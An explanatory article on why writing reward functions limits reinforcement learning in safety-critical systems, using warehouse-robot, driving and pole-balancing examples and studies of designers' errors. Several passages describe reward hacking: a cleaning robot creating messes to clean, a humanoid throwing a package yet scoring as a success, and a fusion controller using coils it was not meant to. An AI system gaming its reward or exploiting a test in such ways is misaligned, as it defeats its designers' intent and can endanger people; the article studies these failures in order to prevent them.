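# Reward engineering as a bottleneck in deploying reinforcement learning in safety-critical systems

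## What does a reward function do, and why does it matter more when failure is dangerous?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to control something by trial and error. It tries an action, receives a number called the reward, and over many attempts shifts towards actions that bring higher rewards. The reward function is the code that computes this number. Engineers have used this method to build programs that beat the best human players at Go, robots that walk over rough ground, and controllers that hold the plasma in an experimental fusion reactor. Each time, somebody first had to write a reward function. Reward engineering is the work of choosing the function's terms, setting their weights, testing the results and revising. A fair number of researchers think this work, more than the learning, keeps reinforcement learning out of places where a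 mistake can hurt someone.

### A robot with a package

*Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2025) uses the running example of a robot that has to carry a package across a warehouse without hitting the forklifts, workers and other robots moving around it.

The state of the warehouse at any moment is where the robot is, whether it has the package, where everyone else is and which way they are moving. When the robot takes an action, such as moving one step north, the warehouse enters a new state. Because people wander about, the same action can lead to several states, each with its own probability. States, actions and these probabilities make up a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of a control problem. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and the action, not on how the robot got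 there. A policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. It is usually a neural network, and training changes it.

The reward function attaches a number to every step. Suppose an engineer settles on −1 for each ordinary move, to discourage dawdling, +20 for the move that delivers the package, and −50 for a move that hits a person, which also ends the run. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with later ones counting for less:

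r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward once for every step of delay. Say γ is 0.9 and the robot delivers on its fourth move. The return is

−1 + 0.9 × (−1) + 0.81 × (−1) + 0.729 × 20 = 11.87.

The robot could also take a six-move detour on which it never meets anybody, for a return of 7.71. The four-move route runs through an aisle where people work, and if the robot hits someone there on its third move, the return is −42.4. Training looks for the policy with the highest average return, so with these numbers a perfectly trained robot will drive through the aisle as long as it hits someone on fewer than about 7.7% of trips, or one in thirteen.

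The figure of one in thirteen follows from four numbers that each looked reasonable, and nobody chose it directly. An engineer who wanted one in ten thousand would have to set the penalty near 51,000. In a real warehouse, the engineer could not calculate the required penalty, because nobody knows the collision probabilities in advance.

### What the user wants and what the reward pays for

The warehouse owner's intended objective is for the packages to arrive and the staff to stay unhurt, whether or not anyone has written it down. The code with the values −1, 20 and −50 is a proxy reward, which stands in for that objective during training. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a reward function as only an observation about what its designer wants, made with particular training situations in mind. In a new situation, the same reward may lead to behavior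 the designer never intended.

A proxy reward can differ from the intended objective even when the robot completes its task. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) wanted a simulated humanoid to walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it gently to a target. Eureka, a program in which a language model drafts and revises reward code, produced a reward that led the humanoid to throw the package to the target instead. The benchmark's test counted this as a success.

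Often the most faithful reward is also the simplest, such as 1 if the package arrives and nobody is hurt, and 0 otherwise. A reward like this, which comes only at rare events, is called sparse, and it is easy to write but hard to learn from. The 2025 thesis *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* explains that until some reward comes in, the learner has nothing with which to update its parameters, so it keeps acting at random, and a random walk through a large warehouse can take a very long time to reach the right shelf. *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) recounts that when OpenAI measured this effect on the video game Dota 2, a program with rewards only for winning and losing trained about ten times more slowly than one that also received rewards along the way.

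Reward shaping means adding such intermediate rewards, for instance a small one for every metre closer to the shelf. Careless shaping changes which policy is optimal. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) describes how experts typically shape rewards by ad hoc trial and error.

Reward hacking occurs when an agent scores highly on the proxy reward but does badly on the intended objective. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of a cleaning robot that earns reward for cleaning up messes, so it creates new messes to clean up.

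In practice, reward engineering means repeatedly proposing a reward, training a policy on it, looking at what the policy does, and changing the reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) notes that this process has been nicknamed "graduate student descent". Mathewson gives an example from Sony's program for the racing game Gran Turismo. The engineers had rewarded progress along the track, and a car behind a fast opponent learned to stay there because it could keep making progress without risking a crash. The engineers had to add a separate reward for overtaking.

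### When failure is dangerous

In a racing game, another pass through the loop takes computer time. A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people, or seriously damage equipment or the environment, so the loop can hardly be run on the real system. An untrained policy acts more or less at random and learns to avoid collisions by having them. It also needs a lot of practice. Lee and colleagues allowed 50 million steps for a tabletop task with a robot arm, spread over 2,048 simulated copies of the table. One real arm taking a step every second would need nineteen months.

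So engineers do most of the trial and error in a simulator, where a collision hurts nobody, and then move the policy to the real machine. But a simulator includes only the situations its builders thought of, so a gap in the reward stays hidden if the simulator never produces a situation where it matters. Suppose the simulated workers always step out of the robot's way. The collision penalty then rarely applies, penalties of 50 and 50,000 lead to the same policy, and the engineer can't tell which one the job needs until the robot is in the warehouse. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, describes a related hypothetical case in the same warehouse. After training in the main corridor, the robot finds a shortcut that it has seldom visited. Its learned model of the building predicts high reward and no danger there, because the model's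 training data didn't include the forklifts that use the shortcut.

Something like this happened on a tokamak, a ring-shaped fusion device that confines plasma with magnetic coils. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the first learned controller to succeed held the plasma stable for two seconds, but it later emerged that the controller had been using coils meant for another purpose. Nobody had specified that it should leave them alone. The team removed those coils from the controller's set of actions and retrained it, and the new controller worked without straining the machine. This fix changed the actions rather than the reward, but reward functions invite the same kind of omission, because anything their author leaves out has no effect on the reward.

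Simulation catches faults if someone measures the right quantity. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a simulated care task in which a robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch while at one point pressing on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms. Contact force is hard to see on video, so an engineer who only watched the recordings might well have passed the policy. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Automata-encoded Objectives* (Balakrishnan, Jakšić and colleagues, 2022) singles out safety-critical systems because reward hacking, a nuisance in many settings, leads to unacceptable failures in these systems.

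### The bottleneck claim

Lee and colleagues have a compact notation for what is at stake. Let I be an instruction that describes what the user wants, E the environment, R a reward function and L the learning algorithm, so that L(E, R) is the policy that comes out of training. Let S be a score for how well that policy's behaviour fits the instruction. Reward design is the search for the R that makes

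S(L(E, R), I)

as large as possible. Someone who wants a better robot can work on L or on R. The bottleneck claim is that in safety-critical applications R sets the limit. Better algorithms do not help if nobody can write the right reward, because a stronger L only collects more of whatever R pays for.

Changing only the reward function R can greatly affect how well a policy performs. In one run from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a language model wrote eight different rewards for teaching a simulated robot arm to press a button, and the same algorithm trained a policy on each for a million steps. The best policy succeeded 89% of the time, while the worst never succeeded.

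A reward is "right" only if it is faithful to the objective and the algorithm can learn from it. The second requirement makes R depend on L, because a better learner can cope with a sparser reward. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) points out that accurate rewards are often easy to specify when they are sparse. DeepMind's Go program, for example, received a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and zero for everything before that, although Mathewson notes that even there the designers had to settle on a computable rule for who has won. The bottleneck claim therefore assumes that progress on L will not soon make R easy to write.

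Daniel Dewey, an AI safety researcher, stated an early and very general version of this idea in his 2014 AAAI symposium paper, *Reinforcement Learning and the Reward Engineering Principle*. The principle is that as reinforcement learning systems become more general and autonomous, designing rewards that bring about the desired behaviour becomes both more important and more difficult. This describes a trend, so it could be true even if reward design had been easy in 2014. The warehouse example makes it plausible. A robot that can drive anywhere, lift things and open doors has many more ways of earning reward that its designer did not foresee than one on a rail that can only stop or go, and it probably has fewer people watching it.

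*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) makes it fairly clear why the trouble took a while to show. Researchers tested their algorithms on games, which come with a score, while tasks such as ordering food, answering emails and running a business do not. Mathewson, at Google DeepMind, builds on the same contrast. He distinguishes "the Reward Problem" (where the reward comes from) from "the RL Problem" (how to maximise it efficiently once it exists). He goes further than anyone else cited here, writing that if people must define a reward function before a system can act in each of many new environments, "then RL in the real-world will not work".

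People who build controllers tend to make weaker claims about the importance of the reward. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023) names three of the drawbacks that have limited the use of reinforcement learning in fusion. One is the difficulty of specifying a reward that is learnable and also produces accurate control, and the other two are separate problems, a persistent error in tracking the target and long training times. Delgrange and colleagues treat reward design as an engineering burden, which they try to reduce by writing rewards only for single rooms of the warehouse.

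Papers from 2026 describe the problem in stronger terms than earlier ones. Delgrange calls reward design "a persistent source of brittleness". *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that the practical success of reinforcement learning is "fundamentally constrained by the quality of the learning signal", but it also makes the milder claim that reward design is an important challenge alongside the capability of the algorithm. Only the first claim describes a bottleneck. *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) speaks of a "broken promise" and is mainly about systems of several learners, where a reward that produces cooperation at one stage of training may produce defection a thousand rounds later because the other learners have changed. Most of these papers also propose a remedy, which gives their authors some reason to describe the problem in strong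 terms.

The problem also arises in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue what people intend. The essay *Reward Function Design* asks which reward functions, if any, would keep far more capable future agents from ruthlessly seeking power. It cites human social instincts as evidence that such reward functions exist, but does not claim to have a full answer. A companion post calls for a research field devoted to the question.

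## Why is it hard to put what a user wants into one number?

The warehouse owner wanted only two things, packages delivered and staff unhurt, yet four plausible numbers still led to a collision rate that nobody had picked. Most safety-critical controllers have to meet many more requirements. A realistic self-driving car has more than 200, including traffic rules, safety, passenger comfort, and legal and ethical demands, according to earlier work on self-driving cars cited in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Berducci and Grosu, 2022).

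### Every weight is an exchange rate

Engineers usually combine requirements by scoring each one separately and adding up the scores with weights:

R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w₂₀₀R₂₀₀

Doubling every weight leaves the best policy unchanged, so only the ratios between weights matter. Each ratio sets a trade-off, such as how much hard braking the car should accept to avoid drifting a metre out of its lane, or how many minutes of delay are worth a given cut in the chance of a crash. Two hundred weights imply 19,900 such ratios, one for every pair, and nobody has agreed on them. Leaving a requirement out doesn't avoid the choice, because it amounts to a weight of zero. Minor matters are hard to weigh too. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) quotes an earlier remark on how hard it is to put "a meaningful dollar figure on scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork".

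Berducci and Grosu use a much smaller problem to show how requirements conflict. A cart carries an upright pole along a track and must reach a target within a set time. The pole must not fall or touch an obstacle hanging over the track, the cart must stay within the track's limits, and for comfort the pole should stay nearly upright as often as possible. An upright pole would hit the obstacle, so the cart has to let the pole tip, pass underneath and then bring it upright again. An engineer might give a reward of 1 for every step with the pole upright and 100 for reaching the target, in a run that ends at the target or after 500 steps. A cart that never moves collects 500. One that passes under the obstacle and reaches the target at step 200 collects at most 300, so the best policy under this reward is to stay put.

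In that example better weights would help. Sometimes no weights will. El Mabsout, Abdelgawad and Mancuso (2025), in *Closing the intent-to-behavior gap via Fulfillment Priority Logic*, describe a toy model in which two objectives compete. The controller puts efforts b₁ and b₂, each between 0 and 1, into the two objectives, and each effort undermines the other. With the competition at full strength, the objectives reach the levels

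f₁ = b₁(1 − b₂) and f₂ = b₂(1 − b₁).

Splitting effort equally, with 0.5 for each objective, brings both to 0.25, for a total of 0.5. Putting all the effort into the first brings it to 1 and leaves the second at 0, for a total of 1. An engineer who weights the two equally because both matter therefore gets a controller that leaves one at 0. Other positive weights change only which objective is left at 0, because the weighted sum is always highest when all the effort goes into one objective. El Mabsout and colleagues think this is partly why tuning weights by trial and error, which surveys find is the norm among designers, takes so much labour and gives brittle results.

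One alternative to a single number is to rank requirements without assigning them weights. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) does this for nuTonomy's self-driving cars. A rulebook is a set of rules in order of priority, each with a measure of how badly a drive violates it. Some rules can be left unranked relative to each other. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) gives an example with six rules in which neither of the top two outranks the other, and the rulebook sets no trade-off between them. A reward function, by contrast, gives every drive a score, so for any two drives it must either rank one higher or treat them as equal.

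### Aims that no single reward can express

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis in 2004. It holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. If the hypothesis is true, the right reward always exists and the engineer's problem is to find it.

Abel and colleagues tested the idea on rewards of the standard kind, which depend only on the present state and action. Such rewards are called Markov rewards. The authors found tasks that no Markov reward captures, and the smallest needs only two states and two actions. Let the warehouse robot pass two shelves on every round, and let the owner want it to pick up exactly one crate, from either shelf. The reward is some number a for picking at the first shelf and b for passing it by, then c for picking at the second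 and d for passing it by. The two acceptable rounds earn a + d and b + c. The two unacceptable ones earn a + c, with two crates, and b + d, with none. If both acceptable rounds earned more than both unacceptable ones, it would follow that

(a + d) + (b + c) > (a + c) + (b + d).

Both sides equal a + b + c + d, so no choice of numbers works. Discounting doesn't change this, because it multiplies c and d by the same factor.

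An engineer can fix this by including in the state whether the robot already has a crate, since the reward can then penalise a second pick. But each yes-or-no fact added to the state doubles the number of possible states, so twenty of them multiply it by about a million. The same problem arises beyond the shelf example. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no matching reward. A reward existed less often when the acceptable policies differed more from one another.

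*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* gives an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that there isn't one. The algorithm needs a full list of the states, the transition probabilities and the acceptable policies, and an engineer working on a self-driving car has none of these. The paper also proves that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that suits both. This result is probably more worrying for anyone who trains in a simulator and deploys on a real machine, because a reward can be right for the simulator and wrong for the machine even if the task stays the same.

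Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what a user's preferences must be like for the hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a ranking of histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and of lotteries over histories. A Markov reward that reproduces the ranking exists if and only if the ranking satisfies five axioms. Four of them come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

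- Completeness: the user can compare any two lotteries, even if only to call them equally good.
- Transitivity: a user who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: if the user prefers A to B, mixing each with the same chance of some third outcome doesn't reverse the preference.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.

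Bowling and colleagues added the fifth axiom, which concerns time. Putting the same step t in front of two histories must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on that step. The shelf example breaks this axiom because the owner prefers a pass at the second shelf after a pick at the first, but prefers a pick at the second after a pass at the first. Multiplying a preference by a factor between 0 and 1 cannot reverse it.

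Ordinary safety aims can break the other axioms. The gaps in a rulebook violate completeness, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that accepting the reward hypothesis means giving up goals that contain incomparable or incommensurable values. An owner who will not accept any added risk of death for a quicker delivery violates continuity, which requires that some risk be small enough to accept. The penalty of 51,000 in the warehouse sets a break-even point of this kind.

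A limit on risk violates independence, as Bowling and colleagues show with an example much like this one. The owner wants as many deliveries as possible, provided that the chance of a collision in a shift stays at or below 1 in 10,000. Plan A makes 50 deliveries with no risk of collision. Plan B makes 100 with a risk of 2 in 10,000, so the owner must choose A. Now suppose the owner tosses a coin before each shift and leaves the robot parked if it lands tails. Plan A then averages 25 deliveries, while plan B averages 50 with a risk of 1 in 10,000, which the limit allows. The owner must now prefer B, even though the same coin toss was added to both plans.

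The fault may lie in the limit as easily as in the reward, since it's odd that a coin toss should make a dangerous plan acceptable. Bowling and colleagues take no position on the hypothesis, but their theorem reduces the dispute to whether a sensible goal must obey the axioms. The narrower problem for engineers is that regulators and operators do state limits of this kind, and in general no reward function is equivalent to them.

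Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that if a user has several rewards and a rule for trading them off, a single Markov reward can reproduce the resulting ranking of policies only if the rule is a weighted sum. Apart from degenerate cases, this excludes three rules that engineers use. One is strict priority, where speed counts only between equally safe policies. Another is maximising whichever objective is doing worst, as someone who wanted a compromise in El Mabsout and colleagues' model might do. The third is maximising one objective subject to a minimum on another.

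Skalse and Abate reach a similar result for caution about risk. Suppose one policy always earns 5, while another earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise. The gamble has the higher average, 5.5, so training favours it. Economists model a cautious person by applying a function that flattens out, such as the square root, to the payoff before averaging. The certain 5 then counts for 2.24 and the gamble for 1.66. Skalse and Abate prove that, for any discount factor of at least 0.5, no new reward can have a return equal to the square root of the old one for every possible sequence of states and actions. Any reward that ranks all sequences in the same order as the old one has a return of the form bG + a, where G is the old return and a and b are constants, so its return can't flatten out as G grows. The underlying reason is that a cautious agent's next choice depends on how much it has already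 gained, which a Markov reward can't reflect unless the state contains that total.

An instruction such as "you should always be able to return to the start" is hard to express as a reward because it concerns what the robot could do, whereas a reward depends on what it does. A robot can obey the instruction without ever going back. Someone who knows the building can list every spot with no way back and attach a penalty to each one, but the list is useless in another building. Instructions like this are valuable for safety because simulators can underestimate danger. If the simulator was wrong, a robot that keeps away from places where an accident could easily happen has some margin for error, which a robot that has only learned to avoid the simulated accidents may lack.

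Skalse and Abate acknowledge that for any policy that always takes the same action in a given state, there is a Markov reward that makes it optimal. These impossibility results apply when the reward must also rank the other policies correctly. Skalse and Abate consider the ranking more important because training on a hard problem seldom finds the optimum, so it matters which of the imperfect policies scores best. A further reason is that an engineer who could write down the ideal policy would not need reinforcement learning.

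Several rewards can express goals that a single reward cannot. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that, for any set of policies with fixed actions, some vector of rewards can single out that set. In the example of the two shelves, one reward could count picks and the other could count passes, with a minimum of one each. Bowling and colleagues point out that gaining this expressive power always means giving up at least one axiom. Algorithms exist for many such aims, including strict priorities and limits, and engineers can also state requirements outside the reward as constraints or logical formulas.

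### How discounting can favour the riskier route

The return contains one more number that the engineer has to choose, the discount factor γ, and it can reverse a preference for safety even when there is only one objective. Take a vehicle that earns 1 for arriving safely and 0 otherwise. A slow route succeeds with probability 0.99 and takes 100 steps. A fast route succeeds with probability 0.80 and takes 50. Anyone who wants the vehicle to arrive safely would choose the slow route. With γ = 0.99, however, the expected returns are

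slow: 0.99 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.362

fast: 0.80 × 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.484

so the learner takes the route that fails twenty times as often. The slow route scores higher only if 0.99γ¹⁰⁰ is greater than 0.80γ⁵⁰. Dividing both sides by 0.99γ⁵⁰ gives γ⁵⁰ > 0.808, and hence γ above about 0.9957.

A discount factor of 0.99 has the same effect on the ranking as a 1% chance, at every step, that the run stops and yields no further reward. A 100-step trip would then have only a 37% chance of reaching its end, so the extra fifty steps lower the slow route's score more than the real hazards lower the fast route's. Skalse and Abate describe discount factors of 0.9 or more as typical, and at 0.9 the fast route would score 157 times as high as the slow one.

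The threshold also depends on the length of each time step. If the controller makes twice as many decisions per second, both routes take twice as many steps, and γ must exceed about 0.9979. Speeding up the controller without changing γ therefore makes its behavior riskier, even though the reward is the same.

A penalty for failure can fix the example. If failures come at the end of each route, any penalty larger than about 1.04 makes the slow route score higher at γ = 0.99. But the penalty is another exchange rate, and its right size depends on γ, the route lengths and the risks. Penalties also don't help much with harm that comes late. At γ = 0.99, a penalty of 1,000 that comes 500 steps after the decision that caused it counts for less than 7 when the decision is made.

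Setting a separate limit for safety doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Berducci and Grosu count each safety violation as 1 and cap the expected discounted total, which they interpret as a failure probability discounted over time. If the fast route's failures all come at step 50, its 20% risk counts as 12.1%, so a 15% cap would allow it.

Engineers can't always set γ to 1, because the total reward in a task that never ends might then grow without limit. Bowling and colleagues let the discount factor vary from step to step, and credit Silviu Pitis with arguing that a fixed discount can't capture every preference a rational person might have. In the route example, a factor of 1 on every step of the drive would restore the ranking by probability of safe arrival.

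### Rewards that are easy to learn from

The reward of 1 for a safe arrival is also sparse, so it is hard to learn from. The obvious remedy is to reward progress. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm set out to train an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It collected reward on the part of each circle that brought it closer to the goal and lost nothing on the way back.

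*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) illustrates the mistake with a track of four positions in a row and a goal after the last. Each move between positions gives a reward of −1, and the final move onto the goal gives 100. To help the learner, the engineer adds a bonus of 3 for each forward move between positions. Going straight to the goal now earns 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106. Moving one position forward and one back earns 2 − 1 = 1, and the learner can repeat that forever. Without discounting, 107 repetitions earn more than going straight to the goal. If the engineer also subtracts 3 for each backward move, a round trip earns 2 − 4 = −2, the same as before the bonus.

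Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. The engineer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is higher for states that seem closer to success. On the track, the potentials are 0, 3, 6 and 9. For a move from s to s′ the learner receives, besides the ordinary reward,

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

To see what this does to a whole run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, add up the extra rewards with their discounts:

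[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second takes it away again. The second contributes γ²Φ(s₂), which the third takes away. The sum collapses like a telescope, and after T steps only its two ends remain. As *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) writes it, the new return G′ is related to the old return G by

G′ = G + γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The term γᵀΦ(s_T) approaches zero if γ is below 1, the potentials are bounded, and the run continues indefinitely. Φ(s₀) depends only on the starting state, which no policy can influence. Every policy's expected return therefore shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. This holds for any bounded potential, though a poorly chosen one may slow learning.

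Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that extra reward without this form makes a worse policy optimal in some environments. An engineer who uses another form therefore needs to know more about the environment. The 1998 bicycle bonus didn't have this form, because it rewarded the agent for moving toward the goal but didn't penalize it for moving away.

The best potential would be the highest return obtainable from each state. Finding that return would require solving the problem first, but a rough estimate is enough. In a grid world where each move succeeds 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues divided the distance to the goal by 0.8 to estimate the number of moves still needed, and used the negative of that number as the potential.

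The engineer has to set the potential of every final state to zero, or a robot may keep points it should lose when a run ends. Suppose that the potential in the warehouse rises from 0 at the gate to 100 beside the right shelf, and that a collision ends the run with a penalty of 50. If the final state keeps its potential, a robot that crashes beside the shelf keeps up to 100 points for getting there, which can exceed the penalty. If the final state's potential is zero, the last step subtracts those points.

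Later attempts to extend the theorem show how easily the guarantee is lost. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) traces this history. In 2012 Devlin and Kudenko allowed the potential to change over time and kept the guarantee. In 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues published a method for converting any extra reward into a potential-based one, but in 2022 Behboudian and colleagues showed that the conversion can change the optimal policy. They proposed a method that gradually reduces the extra reward to zero during training. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* notes that modern systems also reuse old experience, learn from their own estimates and rescale rewards during training. Each practice adds conditions for the guarantee to hold.

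Even where the theorem applies in full, it guarantees only that shaping preserves the best behavior under the original reward. If the warehouse robot earns the most reward by driving through the aisle where people work, that will still be its best route under any potential. Engineers therefore have to get the weights, the limits and the discount factor right before they use shaping to make the reward easier to learn from.

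### When the designer expects something else

Choosing a reward also requires the designer to predict what a trained robot will do with it, and that prediction depends on what the designer believes about the robot and its surroundings. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) bases its account of faulty rewards on these beliefs. In its example, a robot can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe state, and the robot can do nothing more after reaching either. A supervisor who has the switches mixed up writes a reward that they believe will make the robot press the safe switch. The robot maximises the reward correctly and ends up in the unsafe state.

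Mechergui and Sreedharan describe what a person wants as a set of expectations about how often the robot visits certain states. For example, the frequency should be zero for a collision and above zero for the delivery point. A reward is acceptable to the person if every policy they think the robot might choose would meet all the expectations in the world as they imagine it. The reward is misspecified if at least one policy that is optimal in the robot's actual world breaks an expectation.

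Mechergui and Sreedharan use these definitions to prove that there may be no reward that is both acceptable to the person and correct for the robot. They prove this with the switches example, where any reward that sends the real robot to the safe state would, in the supervisor's picture, send it to the unsafe one, so the supervisor would reject it. They conclude that it makes no sense in such a case to look for the person's "true" reward. This is a criticism of inverse reward design, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' method for recovering one reward that fits both the situation the designer had in mind and the actual one. Mechergui and Sreedharan argue that the person's expectations carry over between the two situations, rather than a reward.

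In this example the supervisor lacks a fact, and labelling the switches would fix the problem without a new theory of rewards. But nobody can correct a wrong belief without knowing which belief is wrong, and a real machine has far more than two switches. Mechergui and Sreedharan note that people also leave out things they wrongly think impossible, such as a robot jumping onto a table. The fusion team similarly left out the possibility that its controller would use coils meant for another purpose.

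Correct beliefs about the machine aren't always enough, because the designer must also work out which policy maximises the reward. Few people could tell from the numbers in the warehouse reward how likely the best policy would be to cause a collision. Mechergui and Sreedharan therefore have the robot treat the reward as evidence of what the designer intended. Their algorithm infers which states the designer probably meant the robot to reach or avoid, then asks the designer questions to clarify that intent.

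## What mistakes do engineers make when they write rewards?

It is hard to predict which policy a reward will favour, even on a grid of sixteen squares. Booth and colleagues gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, an hour to set up a learning agent for a small game called Hungry Thirsty. Food is in one corner of the grid and water is in another. The agent can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty, and it becomes thirsty again with probability 0.1 at every step. The goal is for the agent to be not hungry for as many of the 200 steps as possible.

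The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A faithful reward is easy to write. It gives 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise, and every algorithm available to the participants could learn from it. All but one participant still added something to guide the learner, and 16 of the 30 submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong for at least one placement of the food and water. Booth and colleagues computed these policies directly, so the errors came from the reward and the chosen discount factor, not from the training.

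One participant gave 1 to the best state, being neither hungry nor thirsty, and −1 to the worst, being both. The participant thought being free of thirst was better than being free of hunger, so hungry but not thirsty got 0.3 and thirsty but not hungry got −0.35. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever. When food and water are in opposite corners of the smaller grid, the walk from water to food takes nine steps, and the agent has only a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of arriving before it gets thirsty again. Each step spent hungry and thirsty gives −1, while staying at the water gives 0.3 on most steps.

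About 83% of the participants chose rewards by judging how good each state is to be in. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over a run, and this accumulation is why the cart in the pole-balancing example earned the most by never moving. One participant said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go", because the agent would stay at the water to collect it instead of looking for food. Yet that participant's own reward function gave 0.5 for this state, and it failed when the food and water were far apart.

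The participants had an hour with an unfamiliar game, unlike engineers in their normal work, and the first 12 had a harder grid of 36 squares. But 25 of the 30 rewards were correct when the food and water were in adjacent corners, so testing only those placements would have missed the faults in 11 of the 16 faulty rewards.

### Tuning a reward by watching the result

Booth and colleagues also surveyed 24 practitioners at two large companies and two universities, all of whom had designed a reward in the past year. Of these, 22 used trial and error. To judge a reward, 18 watched the trained agent and 15 plotted a separate measure of performance, while only two scored example runs. Seven had changed a reward because the agent was exploiting a loophole, and 13 because learning had stalled at a poor level. Engineers thus use the same reward values both to specify the task and to help the agent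 learn, and a change made for one purpose can interfere with the other.

Watching the agent is a less reliable test than it seems. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), people corrected an agent in a simple grid game and then decided whether the updated agent was better. They tended to assume that their feedback had helped. They noticed a deterioration more often when they saw the old and new policies side by side in a situation chosen to make the difference large. The participants were users rather than reward designers, but an engineer who has just spent a day on a new reward term has at least as much reason to think it helped.

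Trial and error can also produce a reward that works with only one learner. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a statistical model that fits its training data and little else. They trained agents on 5,196 rewards for Hungry Thirsty and ranked the rewards by how long the agents stayed free of hunger. Then they changed one setting and ranked the rewards again. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a tau of 0.07, so the two rankings were almost unrelated. Changing the learning rate, which sets how far each new experience shifts the learner's estimates, gave 0.11.

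A comparison of four algorithms used 107 rewards that participants had written and that were correct at least in the easy placements. Agreement between any two of the algorithms was no better than 0.25. In repeated runs, one reward led to about 139,000 hunger-free steps with the DDQN algorithm and about 15,000 with A2C. These totals cover all of training, so both slow learning and bad final behavior lower them. For two of the algorithms, the best of the 107 rewards was the plain one, which gives 1 for each step without hunger.

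The participants' choices showed the same problem. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct in the easy placements, 15 had already tried a reward that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One of them had tried a reward that averaged 138,092 hunger-free steps with DDQN but submitted one that averaged 1,031. Overfitting is fairly easy to find with this test, since for a participant who tried four rewards it makes nine comparisons, any of which could turn up a better reward. The ranking experiments are stronger evidence. They imply that a team has to test its reward again when it changes its algorithm or discount factor, even if the reward stays the same.

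Booth and colleagues recommend writing two rewards, one that defines the task and one that helps a particular algorithm learn. The engineer can then change the second freely and measure every result against the first, which stays fixed.

### Eight checks on published driving rewards

Published rewards are written with more time and thought than those written in an hour for a study. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, including all they could find from the leading robotics and machine learning venues. They examined ten in depth, usually with help from the papers' authors, and devised eight checks for reward functions.

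| What the check looks for | What Knox and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Shaping with no guarantee that it is harmless | 13 of 19 papers used shaping and 2 more arguably did; none of the 8 shaped rewards examined in depth came with a guarantee |
| A ranking of drives that people would reject | 7 of 9 rewards ranked a crash above staying parked |
| Too much tolerance of risk | All 9 rewards, including the 2 that passed the previous check |
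| Loopholes that a trained policy exploits | No catastrophic case, one milder one |
| Missing outcomes | No count |
| Outcomes that count twice | No count |
| Tuning by trial and error | All 8 papers whose authors described their process |
| Gaps in the published description of the problem | 9 of 10 papers |

A reward that fails any of the first four checks has a fault, while failing one of the last four is only a warning.

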